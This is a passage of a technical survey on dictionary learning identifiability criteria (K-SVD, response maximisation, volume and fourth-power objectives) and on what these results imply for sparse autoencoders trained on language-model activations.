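$$\min_{D,X}\ \|Y-DX\|_F^2 \quad\text{subject to at most } s \text{ nonzeros in each code.}$$

K-SVD minimizes the squared reconstruction error while allowing each sample at most $s$ nonzero coefficients. It alternates between finding sparse codes and updating the atoms one at a time, each by a singular value decomposition. This criterion does not penalize the size of the coefficients, so it avoids the shrinkage that moves the Lasso minimum away from the true dictionary. If the samples are noiseless and each has at most $s$ active atoms, the true dictionary has zero error and is a global minimum, however much its atoms overlap.

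The difficulty starts when the samples are only approximately sparse. Schnass (2013), in *On the Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionaries via the Minimisation Principle Underlying K-SVD*, analysed codes with a few large coefficients and many small ones, in random positions and with random signs. Her theorems require the dictionary to be tight, which means that

$$\sum_k \langle a_k, v\rangle^2 = \frac Kd\,\|v\|_2^2 \quad\text{for every vector } v .$$

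The atoms of a tight dictionary cover all directions equally. Examples are an orthonormal basis, two orthonormal bases side by side, and the overcomplete example's three atoms at 0, 60 and 120 degrees.

The case $s = 1$ shows why tightness matters. Let $c_1$ be the largest coefficient, and give every code length 1. The criterion assigns each sample to one atom, and the best direction for atom $k$ is the leading eigenvector of the second-moment matrix of its samples. If $c_1$ is large enough for the assignments to be correct, this matrix is proportional to

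$$c_1^2\,a_ka_k^\top + \frac{1-c_1^2}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq k} a_ja_j^\top .$$

The second term comes from the small coefficients and pulls the eigenvector away from $a_k$ unless $a_k$ is itself an eigenvector of $D_0D_0^\top$. The atoms of a basis can all meet this condition only if they are orthonormal. Some overcomplete dictionaries that are not tight also meet it, such as those made of several tight sets of atoms in mutually perpendicular subspaces, but they need a further condition on $c_1$. Schnass leaves open whether tightness is necessary for $s$ above 1.

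She illustrated the effect with 1,000 samples in the plane, each with its smaller coefficient drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.6. The criterion recovered an orthonormal basis, but the learned atoms leaned further towards each other as the basis became more coherent. For an inner product of 0.6, the matrix above gives a lean of 3.9 degrees per atom, which more data would not reduce.

The choice of $s$ also matters, because a true dictionary that is an orthonormal basis is a local minimum only if the $s$-th largest coefficient is strictly larger than the next one. For example, if every sample has two equal coefficients and the user sets $s = 1$, tilting one atom towards another lowers the error.

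In a second experiment, Schnass ran K-SVD on Hadamard–Dirac dictionaries in up to 16 dimensions, with one dominant coefficient per sample. The error fell roughly as $N^{-1/2}$, faster than the $N^{-1/4}$ in her theorem. Starting from a random dictionary worked as well as starting from the true one, so spurious minima caused little trouble in these small examples.

### Maximising responses

The response of an atom to a sample is the absolute value of their inner product. *Local Identification of Overcomplete Dictionaries* replaces the squared projections of K-SVD with a sum of responses:

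$$\max_D\ \sum_n\ \max_{|J|=s}\ \sum_{k\in J}|\langle a_k, y_n\rangle| .$$

For each sample, the criterion adds up the $s$ largest responses. Dropping the square removes the need for tightness. When $s = 1$, the best direction for an atom is the average of its samples, each multiplied by the sign of its response, rather than a leading eigenvector. If the signs are random, the small coefficients cancel in this average and leave a multiple of $a_k$. The two atoms that leaned by 3.9 degrees would therefore stay in place.

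The same idea gives a fast algorithm, iterative thresholding and K signed means (ITKM). It finds the $s$ atoms with the largest responses to each sample, replaces every atom with the signed average of the samples for which it was chosen, and rescales the atoms to length one. Each iteration takes on the order of $dKN$ operations and needs no singular value decompositions. In one test, ITKM and K-SVD both started at the true dictionary, which had three atoms in three dimensions, and were given 4,096 nearly one-sparse samples. As the true atoms were gradually made less orthogonal, K-SVD's error grew while ITKM's stayed low.

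How many active atoms the criterion tolerates depends on which theorem one uses:

- **Exact recovery.** The true dictionary is a local maximum with unlimited noiseless data if the gap between the $s$-th and the next largest coefficient always exceeds $2\mu\|x\|_1$ by some fixed amount. For $s$ equal coefficients, this means $s < 1/(2\mu)$.
- **Approximate recovery.** A local maximum lies close to the true dictionary for $s$ up to the order of $1/(\mu^2\log K)$. The abstract leaves out the logarithm and gives $\mu^{-2}$.

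The second limit grows faster but has much worse constants. For $s$ equal coefficients and no noise, it requires

$$s \leq \frac{1}{72\,\mu^2(\log a+\log\log a)}, \qquad a = 112\,K^2 s\,(\|D_0\|+1).$$

For two maximally incoherent orthonormal bases in 11,000 dimensions, the approximate theorem allows five active atoms, while the exact theorem allows 52. The approximate theorem allows more than the exact one only above about 2.9 million dimensions. Its main practical use is to show that noise and occasional wrong assignments do not destroy the maximum. Wu and Yu's l1 limit has no logarithm, but it covers only noiseless data and a dictionary that is a basis.

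Response maximisation has many inferior local maxima. In preliminary experiments from random starts, ITKM recovered most but not all of the atoms. *Convergence radius and sample complexity of ITKM algorithms for dictionary learning* (2015) introduced a variant that averages residuals, which are what remains of each sample after subtracting its current approximation. This variant needs fewer samples when the data are exactly sparse and noiseless, and in simulations it sometimes reached the true dictionary from a random start. Its proven convergence radius is of order $1/\sqrt s$.

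### Replacing the length constraint with volume

Unit-length atoms are only one way to stop the coefficients from shrinking towards zero. Hu and Huang fix the size of the coefficients instead and make the dictionary as small as possible:

$$\min_{D,X}\ |\det D| \quad\text{subject to } DX=Y \text{ and } \|x^k\|_1\leq 1 \text{ for every atom,}$$

where $x^k$ is the row of coefficients that belongs to atom $k$. The determinant is the volume of the box spanned by the atoms. Rescaling the atoms to length one turns the objective into the product

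$$|\det D|\cdot\prod_k\|x^k\|_1 .$$

With random signs, minimizing the l1 norm alone pushes overlapping atoms apart. Moving them apart also increases the volume, which to first order exactly offsets the decrease in the l1 norm.

To see this, we tilt the dictionary to $D_0(I+tA)$, as in the first-order test. The atom lengths are now free, so we can set the diagonal of $A$ to zero. The determinant then does not change to first order, and the overlap term $M_{kj}\|x^j\|_1$ disappears from $u_k$. The volume criterion therefore has a sharp local minimum at the true basis exactly when l1 would have one with the same codes and orthonormal atoms.

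With the sign of sample E changed, the six-sample example fails the l1 test but passes this one. Without the overlap term, the left sides fall from 4.8 and 5.6 to 1.5 and 2, well below the limit of 4.

### Why the volume guarantee is global

Let $\tilde X$ be the true coefficients, with each row divided by its l1 norm. Any competing basis has coefficients $W\tilde X$ for some invertible matrix $W$, and its volume is the true volume divided by $|\det W|$. The true dictionary is therefore optimal if no allowed $W$ has a determinant larger than 1 in absolute value. This condition does not involve the dictionary, so the dictionary's coherence has no effect on it.

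Hu and Huang's scattering condition requires that

$$\|w^\top\tilde X\|_1 \geq \|w\|_2 \quad\text{for every vector } w,$$

with equality only when $w$ has a single nonzero entry. Every row of an allowed $W$ has $\|w^\top\tilde X\|_1\leq 1$, so its Euclidean length is at most 1. By Hadamard's inequality, a determinant is never larger than the product of the lengths of its rows, so $|\det W|\leq 1$. Equality requires perpendicular rows of length 1 with one nonzero entry each. Such a $W$ only reorders the atoms and changes their signs. Nothing in the argument requires $W$ to be close to the identity, which is why the conclusion is global.

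The condition also has a geometric form. The weighted sums of the samples' rescaled codes, with each weight between −1 and 1, form a polytope inside the cube with corners at $\pm1$. The codes are sufficiently scattered if this polytope contains the unit ball and its surface touches the ball only at the centres of the cube's faces. Zeros help the polytope reach those points because each zero coefficient leaves a weight free to cancel the other coordinates.

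In two dimensions, we only need to check the directions $w$ for which some sample's combined coefficient is zero. In the modified six-sample example, the ratio of the two sides is 1 along the axes and 1.04 in the other two directions. The true dictionary is therefore the global optimum of the volume criterion, although it is not a local minimum of the l1 objective.

The four samples $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ pass the local test, but in the direction $w = (1,1)$ the ratio is only 0.94. The product of volume and row norms is 7.2 for the true dictionary and 6.4 for one whose atoms point along $a_1+a_2$ and $a_1-a_2$.

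For Bernoulli-Gaussian coefficients and unlimited data, the condition holds for any $p$ strictly between 0 and 1. Take $w$ of length 1, and let $B$ be the sum of $w_k^2$ over the active atoms. The left side of the condition tends to $\mathbb E\sqrt B/p$. Since $B$ is at most 1, $\sqrt B\geq B$, and the average of $B$ is $p$, so this limit is at least 1, with equality only if $w$ has one nonzero entry.

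For finite data, Hu and Huang bound the failure probability by $4\exp(K\log K - Np(1-p))$, so for fixed $p$, a number of samples proportional to $K\log K$ is enough. The bound is too optimistic as printed. For two atoms, $p = 0.5$ and 40 samples, it gives a failure probability below 0.1%. But the scattering condition fails whenever the local test fails, and a normal approximation gives a 6% chance that a given atom fails that test. The order $K\log K$ may still be right, since it matches the l1 results for orthonormal atoms.

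### What the volume criterion achieves in practice

Hu and Huang generated 20 random atoms and 1,000 samples with $p = 0.5$. Their algorithm reached the global optimum in all 100 trials, usually within 500 to 1,000 iterations, which took a few seconds. The l1 objective would typically fail on such data. Random atoms in 20 dimensions have an average absolute inner product of about 0.18. Wu and Yu's lower bound on the dual norm is then about 0.56, above the limit of 0.5.

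The problem remains nonconvex, and the algorithm is not guaranteed to reach the optimum. Checking the scattering condition for given codes is NP-hard in general. The theorem also assumes noiseless data and no more atoms than dimensions.

Removing the overlap term can even hurt when coefficients are positive. If all nonzero coefficients equal 1, the volume criterion requires two atoms to occur together in less than half of each atom's samples, whatever their inner product $\mu$. The l1 criterion raises that limit to $(1+\mu)/2$. Two atoms with inner product 0.6 that occur together in 70% of each atom's samples therefore pass the l1 test and fail the volume test.

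Poe, Tadipatri and colleagues (2026), in *BLISS*, applied the criterion to systems that change over time. In their model, the state $z_t$ follows

$$z_{t+1} = Fz_t + Du_t ,$$

where $F$, $D$ and the sparse inputs $u_t$ are all unknown. If $F$ were known, subtracting $Fz_t$ would leave an ordinary dictionary learning problem. Since it is unknown, a learner can also lower the l1 norm of the inputs by moving part of them into $Fz_t$. Poe and colleagues therefore strengthen the scattering condition so that it holds even after adding any combination of the state variables to the inputs. Every global optimum then recovers $F$ exactly and $D$ up to order and scale.

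They also prove that their volume problem is maximum likelihood estimation for Laplacian inputs. The determinant term of this likelihood cancelled the slope due to overlap in the derivation of the first-order test.

Poe and colleagues ran simulations with 100 state variables and 25 inputs, using 200 to 2,000 time steps and 50 trials per setting. The algorithm went abruptly from almost certain recovery to failure as the inputs became denser or the recordings shorter. It tolerated denser inputs when $F$ was known. They leave noise and overcomplete dictionaries to future work.

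Sun and Huang (2025), in *Global Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionary Learning via L1 and Volume Minimization*, extend the criterion to more atoms than dimensions. Their objective simplifies to

$$\min_{D,X:\ DX=Y}\ \tfrac12\log\det(DD^\top) + \sqrt d\,\Big(\sum_k\|x^k\|_1^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

The polytope built from the codes must now contain a set larger than the unit ball. For three atoms in the plane, this set touches each face of the cube along a circle rather than at a single point. If the codes meet the condition, every global optimum recovers the dictionary. Recovering the codes also requires l1 minimisation to find them when the dictionary is known. For a fixed fraction of active atoms, the theorem requires on the order of $(K^2/d)\log(K^2/d)$ samples. Sun and Huang propose an alternating algorithm, but no known method is guaranteed to find the global optimum.

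### Maximising fourth powers

Zhai, Yang and colleagues proposed a smooth alternative in *Complete Dictionary Learning via ℓ4-Norm Maximization over the Orthogonal Group* (2020). For an orthonormal dictionary, they maximise the sum of the fourth powers of the coefficients:

$$\max_{Q^\top Q=I}\ \sum_{k,n}\big(Q^\top Y\big)_{kn}^4 .$$

An orthogonal matrix preserves the sum of the squared coefficients, so a large sum of fourth powers means that a few coefficients account for most of the sum of squares.

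Suppose the true coefficients are independent with mean zero and variance $v$, and a candidate atom mixes them with weights $w$ of length 1. Its average fourth power is

$$3v^2 + \big(\mathbb E[x^4]-3v^2\big)\sum_k w_k^4 .$$

If the bracket is positive, this expression is largest when $w$ has a single nonzero entry, so the true dictionary is the global maximum. For Bernoulli-Gaussian coefficients the bracket is $3p(1-p)$, which is positive for $0 < p < 1$.

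The coefficients don't need exact zeros, and Laplacian coefficients also satisfy the condition. Gaussian noise with equal variance in all directions doesn't move the maximum, because it adds the same amount to the objective for every $w$. The objective is also simple to optimise. It is convex in $Q$, so maximising its tangent approximation over orthogonal matrices never lowers the objective. Each step cubes the current coefficients, multiplies them by the data and takes the orthogonal matrix nearest to the result.

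However, the bracket can be negative. If the nonzero coefficients are $\pm1$, it equals $p-3p^2$, so the criterion fails once $p$ exceeds 1/3. Fourth powers are also sensitive to outliers, since a sample ten times as long as the others counts 10,000 times as much. If the basis is not orthonormal, the method needs the preconditioning step described earlier, which assumes uncorrelated coefficients.

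### The parent and child under each criterion

Let $P$ be the number of samples with the parent alone, $B$ the number with both features and $C$ the number with the child alone. All coefficients equal 1, and the true atoms are orthogonal. The merged dictionary keeps the parent's atom and replaces the child's with the normalised sum of the two true atoms. Reconstructing a sample with the child alone requires the merged atom and a negative coefficient on the parent's atom.

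| Criterion | True dictionary | Merged dictionary | Merged dictionary scores lower when |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 norm | $P+2B+C$ | $P+1.41B+2.41C$ | $B>2.41C$ |
| Power $\theta=1/2$ | $P+2B+C$ | $P+1.19B+2.19C$ | $B>1.47C$ |
| Number of nonzeros | $P+2B+C$ | $P+B+2C$ | $B>C$ |
| Volume times row norms | $(P+B)(B+C)$ | $(P+C)(B+C)$ | $B>C$ |

A stricter measure of sparsity thus favors the fully merged dictionary sooner. The l1 minimum also moves away from the true dictionary once $B$ exceeds $C$, but at first the child's atom moves only part of the way to its merged position.

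In the earlier data, 80 samples contain the parent alone, 20 contain both features and none contains the child alone. Merging lowers the number of nonzeros from 120 to 100 and the volume score from 2,000 to 1,600. For any power between 0 and 1, the true dictionary is not even a local minimum, because the penalty on the joint samples falls as soon as the child's atom tilts toward the parent's. The number of nonzeros stays at 120 until the tilt reaches 45 degrees, where the parent's coefficient becomes zero in the joint samples.

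Schnass's two criteria do no better. With one atom per sample, the merged dictionary has a lower K-SVD error than the true one (0 against 20) and a higher response total (108 against 100). With two atoms allowed per sample, both dictionaries have zero K-SVD error, so that criterion cannot distinguish them.

Maximising fourth powers without preconditioning cannot return the merged dictionary, because its atoms are not orthogonal. It cannot find the true dictionary here either, because every rotation has the same score. Preconditioning makes the parent-only samples perpendicular to the joint samples, so the merged dictionary becomes the maximum.

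The result for counting depends on the two features always appearing in equal amounts in joint samples. If their sizes vary independently, a merged atom cannot reproduce a joint sample by itself, so both dictionaries need two coefficients. The count is then the same for both dictionaries if the child never occurs alone, and lower for the true dictionary if it sometimes does. The l1 and volume criteria still reject the true dictionary when more than half of the child's total coefficient comes from joint samples.

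### Failures of l1 and failures of sparsity

The l1 norm is a substitute for counting nonzeros, and some of its failures come from that substitution. When atoms overlap and signs are random, the true dictionary can have the fewest nonzeros but a larger l1 norm than its neighbours. Changing the criterion makes sense in such cases.

The colour and shape data with independently varying sizes are another example. Counting nonzeros favours the original features if any samples contain just one feature, because representing those samples with the diagonals takes two atoms. The l1 norm favours the original features only when the share of such samples exceeds the 22% found earlier.

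The volume criterion doesn't correct every failure of this kind. In Wang and colleagues' example with linked coefficient sizes, l1 favours the diagonals over the true atoms. Both dictionaries are orthonormal and each has equal row norms, so the volume criterion favours the diagonals too. So does the sum of fourth powers, which averages about 41,000 for the true atoms and 61,000 for the diagonals. Counting nonzeros identifies the true dictionary, which has 1.34 per sample against 1.78 for the diagonals.

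When features have fixed sizes and a child feature usually occurs with its parent, the merged dictionary is sparser than the true one. A penalty that approximates the number of nonzero coefficients better than l1 does will therefore find the merged dictionary more reliably. Recovering the true atoms requires other information, such as samples in which the features occur separately or evidence about how the data arose.

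| Why l1 fails | Criterion to try | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms of a basis overlap too much | Volume | Noiseless data and well-scattered codes |
| Inactive coefficients are small but not zero | Fourth powers | Orthonormal atoms, or uncorrelated coefficients and preconditioning |
| The Lasso penalty displaces a tight dictionary | K-SVD criterion | The right $s$ and a clear gap after the $s$-th largest coefficient |
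| The Lasso penalty displaces a dictionary that is not tight | Response maximisation | The same, plus random signs and a good starting point |
| A noiseless dictionary has more atoms than dimensions | Sun and Huang's volume criterion | Strongly scattered codes and an optimiser that finds the global optimum |
| A wrong dictionary has a smaller l1 norm but more nonzeros | A power below one | Exact zeros and a start very close to the truth |
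| A wrong dictionary also has fewer nonzeros | None of these | Information other than sparsity |

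## Applying the results to sparse autoencoders

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with an l1 penalty minimises almost the same objective as the Lasso. The autoencoder computes its code with a single layer,

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W(y-b_{\mathrm{dec}})+b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat y = Dz+b_{\mathrm{dec}},$$

and training adjusts the encoder $W$, the decoder $D$ and the two biases to minimise

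$$\frac1N\sum_n\Big(\tfrac12\|y_n-\hat y_n\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_k\|D_k\|_2\,z_{kn}\Big).$$

The columns $D_k$ are the learned atoms. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) gives the l1 method in this form, with the encoder and decoder sharing weights. Many programs leave out the factor ½, so the same λ has half the effect in them.

| Difference from the Lasso theory | Effect on the earlier results |
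|---|---|
| Decoder normalisation | None, if the atoms have length one or the penalty includes their length |
| Biases | Small |
| Non-negative codes | Limits based on random signs fail, and co-occurrence matters instead |
| One-layer encoder | None for orthonormal atoms, otherwise the results weaken |
| Far more latents than dimensions | Theorems for a basis fail, and those for overcomplete dictionaries do not reach realistic sizes |
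| Unknown number of features | The theorems fail as stated, because they assume that $K$ is known |

**Normalisation and biases.** Doubling an atom and halving its coefficient changes neither the reconstruction nor the penalty above, so this objective is equivalent to one with unit-length atoms. A penalty that doesn't depend on the atoms' length needs the same length constraint as the Lasso. An atom that is active in every sample is one cause of failure in the first-order test. The decoder bias removes this cause only if the atom's coefficient is constant.

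**Non-negative codes.** Wu and Yu's limits and the Lasso theorem both rely on the signs of the codes averaging out. With non-negative codes, the test for a local minimum depends on how often features occur together. Dorrell's condition covers non-negative codes and a constant offset, but it assumes exact inference of the codes and does not account for the encoder.

A feature that takes both signs needs two latents pointing in opposite directions. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) counts this as an obstacle to identifiability, because such a pair has coherence 1. For non-negative codes, the pair is less harmful than one would expect from its coherence. Using both latents at once only adds to the l1 norm, so the code with the smallest l1 norm never uses both, though the pair still takes up two latents for one feature.

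For orthonormal atoms and non-negative codes, the exact Lasso code is $z_k=\max(0,\langle a_k,y\rangle-\lambda)$. A ReLU encoder computes this if its weights are the atoms and its bias is $-\lambda$.

Overlapping atoms make the encoder's task much harder. Suppose 40 of 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions are active, all with coefficient 1. The inner product of an inactive atom with the sample typically has magnitude about 0.23, and the largest is about 0.83. A threshold high enough to keep every inactive atom off would also switch off more than a fifth of the active ones. Exact inference avoids this because it takes the other active atoms into account.

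Nelson and colleagues measured the effect on synthetic data of this size. For two training runs, they divided the number of atoms active in both by the number active in either. For one type of autoencoder, this overlap was 0.49 when the encoder produced the codes and 0.91 when orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard search method, found the codes using the same learned dictionaries.

When the dictionary is a basis, the code $D^{-1}y$ is a linear function of the sample, so the encoder can still compute the codes exactly after any small tilt of the atoms that keeps the codes non-negative. A parent and its child therefore merge in an autoencoder as they do under the Lasso. With more atoms than dimensions, encoder errors can raise the objective by different amounts at the true dictionary and at its neighbours, so whether the true dictionary passes or fails the local-minimum test under the Lasso,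 the same result may not hold for an autoencoder.

If a sparse autoencoder has 4,096 latents in 768 dimensions, its dictionary has coherence $\mu$ of at least 0.033, so $1/\mu$ is at most 31. With 40 active latents, it is beyond the range where coherence can guarantee recovery for the joint problem. At this dimension and sparsity, the Lasso theorem of Gribonval and colleagues does not allow more atoms than dimensions. Recovery may still be possible, but these theorems do not establish it.

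**An unknown number of features.** Too few latents cause hedging. With too many, the l1 penalty is lower when the spare latents represent common combinations of features, even if the features are independent. For example, suppose there are two orthogonal features with positive coefficients, and a third latent has an atom pointing along $a_1+a_2$. A sample with both features at size 1 then has an l1 penalty of 1.41 instead of 2, and the penalty on samples with one feature is unchanged. The true atoms remain in the dictionary, but they no longer fire on the joint samples.

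### Shrinkage and the move away from l1

When an atom is orthogonal to the other active ones, the Lasso reduces its coefficient by $\lambda$, or to zero if the coefficient is below $\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.1$, features of size 1 and 0.15 get coefficients of 0.9 and 0.05. SAE researchers call this activation shrinkage or feature suppression, and much of the work on new objectives since 2024 has tried to remove it.

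- **Gated autoencoders** separate the decision that a feature is present from the estimate of its size, so the penalty used for detection need not shrink the estimate.
- **JumpReLU autoencoders** set values below a learned threshold to zero and leave larger values unchanged. Their penalty approximates the number of active latents.
- **TopK autoencoders** have no sparsity penalty. They keep the $k$ largest values for each sample and minimise the reconstruction error. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so that some samples can use more latents than others.

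By 2026, l1 was no longer the leading way to enforce sparsity in sparse autoencoders. Nelson and colleagues call TopK the most popular option, and *Sparse but Wrong* treats BatchTopK and JumpReLU as the state of the art. The l1 results therefore apply most directly to older autoencoders and to the l1 baselines in current papers. A TopK autoencoder is closer to the K-SVD criterion, but with non-negative codes and a one-layer encoder.

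Even without shrinkage, merging features can still lower the sparsity penalty. One JumpReLU training method from Anthropic, which *Sparse but Wrong* also uses, applies a penalty of $\tanh(4z)$ to a coefficient $z$ on a unit-length atom. This penalty rises steeply near zero and is almost flat at $z=1$. In the parent-and-child example, tilting the child's atom by 0.1 radians lowers the penalty on a joint sample by only 0.0008, compared with 0.095 under l1. But a full merger lowers it from 2.00 to 1.00, compared with 1.41 under l1. The penalty would therefore barely push an autoencoder away from the true dictionary if it started there, even though the merged dictionary has a much lower penalty.

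### What reconstruction error leaves undetermined

Much of the theory written for sparse autoencoders omits the sparsity penalty and studies only reconstruction error, which many different dictionaries can reduce to zero. For example, an autoencoder can have only $2d$ latents, one for each vector in any orthonormal basis of the space and one for its negative. If the encoder and decoder share weights, this autoencoder reconstructs every sample exactly, whatever the true features are. However, its codes are dense. In 768 dimensions, the code for a sample equal to one true atom would typically have an l1 norm of about 22 in a randomly rotated basis, compared with 1 with the true dictionary.

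Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, reach a similar conclusion for a broad family of autoencoders. They approximate the reconstruction error by counting only samples with one active feature, and bound the error of this approximation for data that average at most one active feature per sample. The approximate loss is zero if and only if the autoencoder reproduces each feature when it appears alone, which it can do even if none of its latents points along a feature.

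They also show that the problem is piecewise biconvex. As long as the set of features each latent responds to doesn't change, the approximate loss is convex in the encoder when the decoder is fixed, and vice versa. Such problems can have partial minima, where changing only the encoder or only the decoder doesn't reduce the loss. In their example, one latent responds equally to two orthogonal features and a second latent is dead. The loss is 1, although two correct latents would reduce it to 0.

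A partial minimum is weaker than a local minimum, because changing both parts together might still lower the loss. In this example, the working latent can rotate towards one of the features without raising the loss, and the dead latent can then represent the other. The example also depends on the two features being equally important. If one has twice the weight of the other, the mixed latent is no longer a partial minimum. Tang and colleagues propose that these minima explain dead and mixed latents. In support, they found that resetting dead latents lowered the final loss of an autoencoder trained on Llama 3.1 8B.

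Their synthetic benchmark has 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, with about ten active per sample. The autoencoders have 16,000 latents. They count a feature as recovered if some encoder direction has an inner product above 0.95 with it.

| Autoencoder | Features recovered | Average best match |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0% | 0.205 |
| JumpReLU | 0% | 0.237 |
| TopK | 84.9% | 0.983 |
| BatchTopK | 84.8% | 0.981 |

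For comparison, 16,000 random directions would give an average best match of about 0.15. The ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders barely beat this, which looks more like failed training than convergence to a minimum slightly displaced from the true dictionary. The result is therefore weak evidence against the l1 objective itself.

Tang and colleagues' remedy is feature anchoring, a penalty that holds some latents at known feature directions. With anchoring, TopK recovered 87.6% of the unanchored features. Anchoring supplies the information beyond sparsity that is needed to separate the merged parent and child, but the user must already know some of the features.

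### Recovery under extreme sparsity

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, study when an autoencoder recovers both the features and their sizes. Their autoencoder has tied weights, no biases and no l1 penalty. They assume that each feature is independently zero with probability $S$ and that no two atoms have a positive inner product. They prove that the true atoms minimise the reconstruction error in the limit $S\to1$, where almost every sample with any active features has exactly one.

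At lower sparsity, features can shrink or vanish. In one example, the atoms are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, with true coefficients 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The last two features mostly cancel, so the sample is $(0.5,0.2)$ and the autoencoder returns the code $(0.5,0.2,0)$. This code reproduces the sample exactly and has an l1 norm of 0.7, compared with 2.3 for the true code. Exact l1 inference would return the same code. The error arises because the true code is not the sparsest description of the sample, not because of the encoder.

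The assumption about inner products is restrictive because at most $2d$ atoms in $d$ dimensions can avoid positive inner products, and the paper's own synthetic experiment has 200 features in 20 dimensions. The uniqueness theorem also needs an exception. If the four true atoms are the two coordinate axes and their negatives, any rotation of all four also has zero reconstruction error.

As a remedy, Cui and colleagues propose weighting each input dimension separately in the reconstruction error, with smaller weights for dimensions in which many features interfere. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, the reweighted autoencoders scored 3.8 percentage points higher on average in an interpretability test. In this test, one language model describes a latent from the samples that activate it most strongly, and another uses the description to predict which other samples activate it. A higher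 score means that the latents are easier to describe, but not necessarily that they match the features the network uses, since a merged atom for "animal and dog" is also easy to describe.

### When the number of features is unknown

Chen and colleagues define identifiability without fixing $K$. They allow one true feature to correspond to several learned atoms whose positive combination recovers the true direction, which is called feature splitting. Their theorem requires non-negative codes with a bounded number of active features, coefficients that are not too small on average, and nearly orthogonal atoms. It also requires that, for any two features, the share of samples containing one that also contain the other be far below $1/\sqrt K$.

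Under these conditions, some factorisation of the data has the fewest features. Every other factorisation that meets the conditions either matches it or splits its features, up to an error that vanishes as the problem grows. The result holds even when there are more features than dimensions, and it does not assume that the codes come from a random model.

The limit on co-occurrence is the hardest requirement to meet. With 10,000 features the limit is 1%, whereas the l1 rule for two orthogonal atoms allows any co-occurrence below 50%. Independent rare features easily stay under 1%, but a child feature that always appears with its parent has a co-occurrence of 100%, which exceeds both limits.

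A second theorem concerns bias adaptation, a training method that has no l1 penalty and controls how often each latent fires by adjusting its bias. Chen and colleagues prove that a simplified version finds every feature within a constant number of steps if the atoms are Gaussian and the network is wide enough. For 256 features, with three active per sample and equal coefficients, the theorem requires roughly a million latents. In simulations, 2,048 were enough, but recovery dropped sharply as co-occurrence approached $1/\sqrt{256}=0.06$.

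Unlike results about local minima, this theorem establishes whether an algorithm reaches the true features. But it applies to a different algorithm, so it does not show that training with an l1 penalty would succeed on the same data.

### When too few latents may fire

TopK methods set how many latents may fire instead of setting $\lambda$. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested what happens when this number, called L0, is too low. Their smallest experiment has five orthogonal features in 20 dimensions. Each feature is active 40% of the time, so two are active on average. One feature is correlated with the other four.

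With L0 set to 2, a BatchTopK autoencoder learned all five features. With L0 set to 1.8, it drifted away from the true dictionary even when training started there. The other four latents each picked up some of the correlated feature, with a positive sign for positive correlations and a negative sign for negative ones. When the features were uncorrelated, the latents did not mix them.

Reconstruction error causes this drift. In a larger experiment with 50 features, 11 of them active on average, the researchers set L0 to 5. The trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary under the same limit, so comparing autoencoders by reconstruction at equal sparsity would have led to rejecting the true one.

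Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that the true dictionary is not a local minimum for a tied TopK autoencoder whenever some samples have more than $k$ active features. When latent $i$ fires while an active feature $j$ is left out, tilting atom $i$ slightly towards $a_j$ recovers part of the missing feature. This gain is proportional to the tilt, while the error added in other samples grows only with the square of the tilt, so a small enough tilt lowers the total error.

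The proof always gives a positive mixture, so it does not explain the negative mixtures or why uncorrelated features do not mix. The decoder bias, which the proof omits, probably explains both. The bias can supply the average missing amount of feature $j$, so a tilt then helps only if the missing amount covaries with latent $i$. This covariance can be positive, negative or zero.

The starting value of L0 also matters. The autoencoder still learned the right features when L0 fell from 20 to the correct 11, but many latents stayed wrong when L0 rose from 2 to 11. Starting high is therefore safer when the correct L0 is uncertain.

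The correct L0 is unknown for language models, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used the average absolute cosine between decoder vectors as a guide. In the toy data, this average was lowest at the true L0. They trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. In both models, the average rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Performance on more than 100 tasks that predict a concept from a few latents also peaked at an L0 near 200. Most of the public autoencoders they surveyed have an L0 below 100.

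The agreement between the two measures is good evidence that very low values of L0 do harm, but it does not show that the true number of active features is 200. The cosine curve for Gemma was nearly flat over a wide range, and overlapping true features would raise the average cosine even in a perfect dictionary.

### Agreement between training runs

When the true features are unknown, researchers can train two autoencoders from different random seeds and compare their features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this for a layer of Llama 3 8B. With 131,000 latents, only 30% of the features appeared in both runs. ReLU autoencoders with an l1 penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK ones, even at equal sparsity. Chen and colleagues also found more agreement with ReLU than with TopK on Qwen2.5-1.5B with 66,000 latents.

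Nelson and colleagues tried to remove three causes of disagreement. They allowed signed codes, added a penalty that keeps atoms nearly orthogonal if they are active in similar samples, and replaced the one-layer encoder with five steps of an iterative method. Each cell below gives the average cosine between matched atoms, followed by the overlap between the sets of active atoms.

| Autoencoder | Synthetic data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 (images) |
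|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61, 0.11 | 0.81, 0.40 | 0.84, 0.52 |
| Signed codes | 0.94, 0.49 | 0.87, 0.63 | 0.86, 0.52 |
| Signed codes and penalty | 0.93, 0.49 | 0.86, 0.53 | 0.85, 0.59 |
| All three changes | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.80, 0.38 | 0.81, 0.36 |

The standard TopK autoencoder scored poorly partly because the synthetic codes were signed, so it had to represent 4,096 two-sided features with 4,096 one-sided latents. The result in the last row is still impressive, because this problem, with 4,096 atoms and 40 active, is far outside the range of the l1 theorems.

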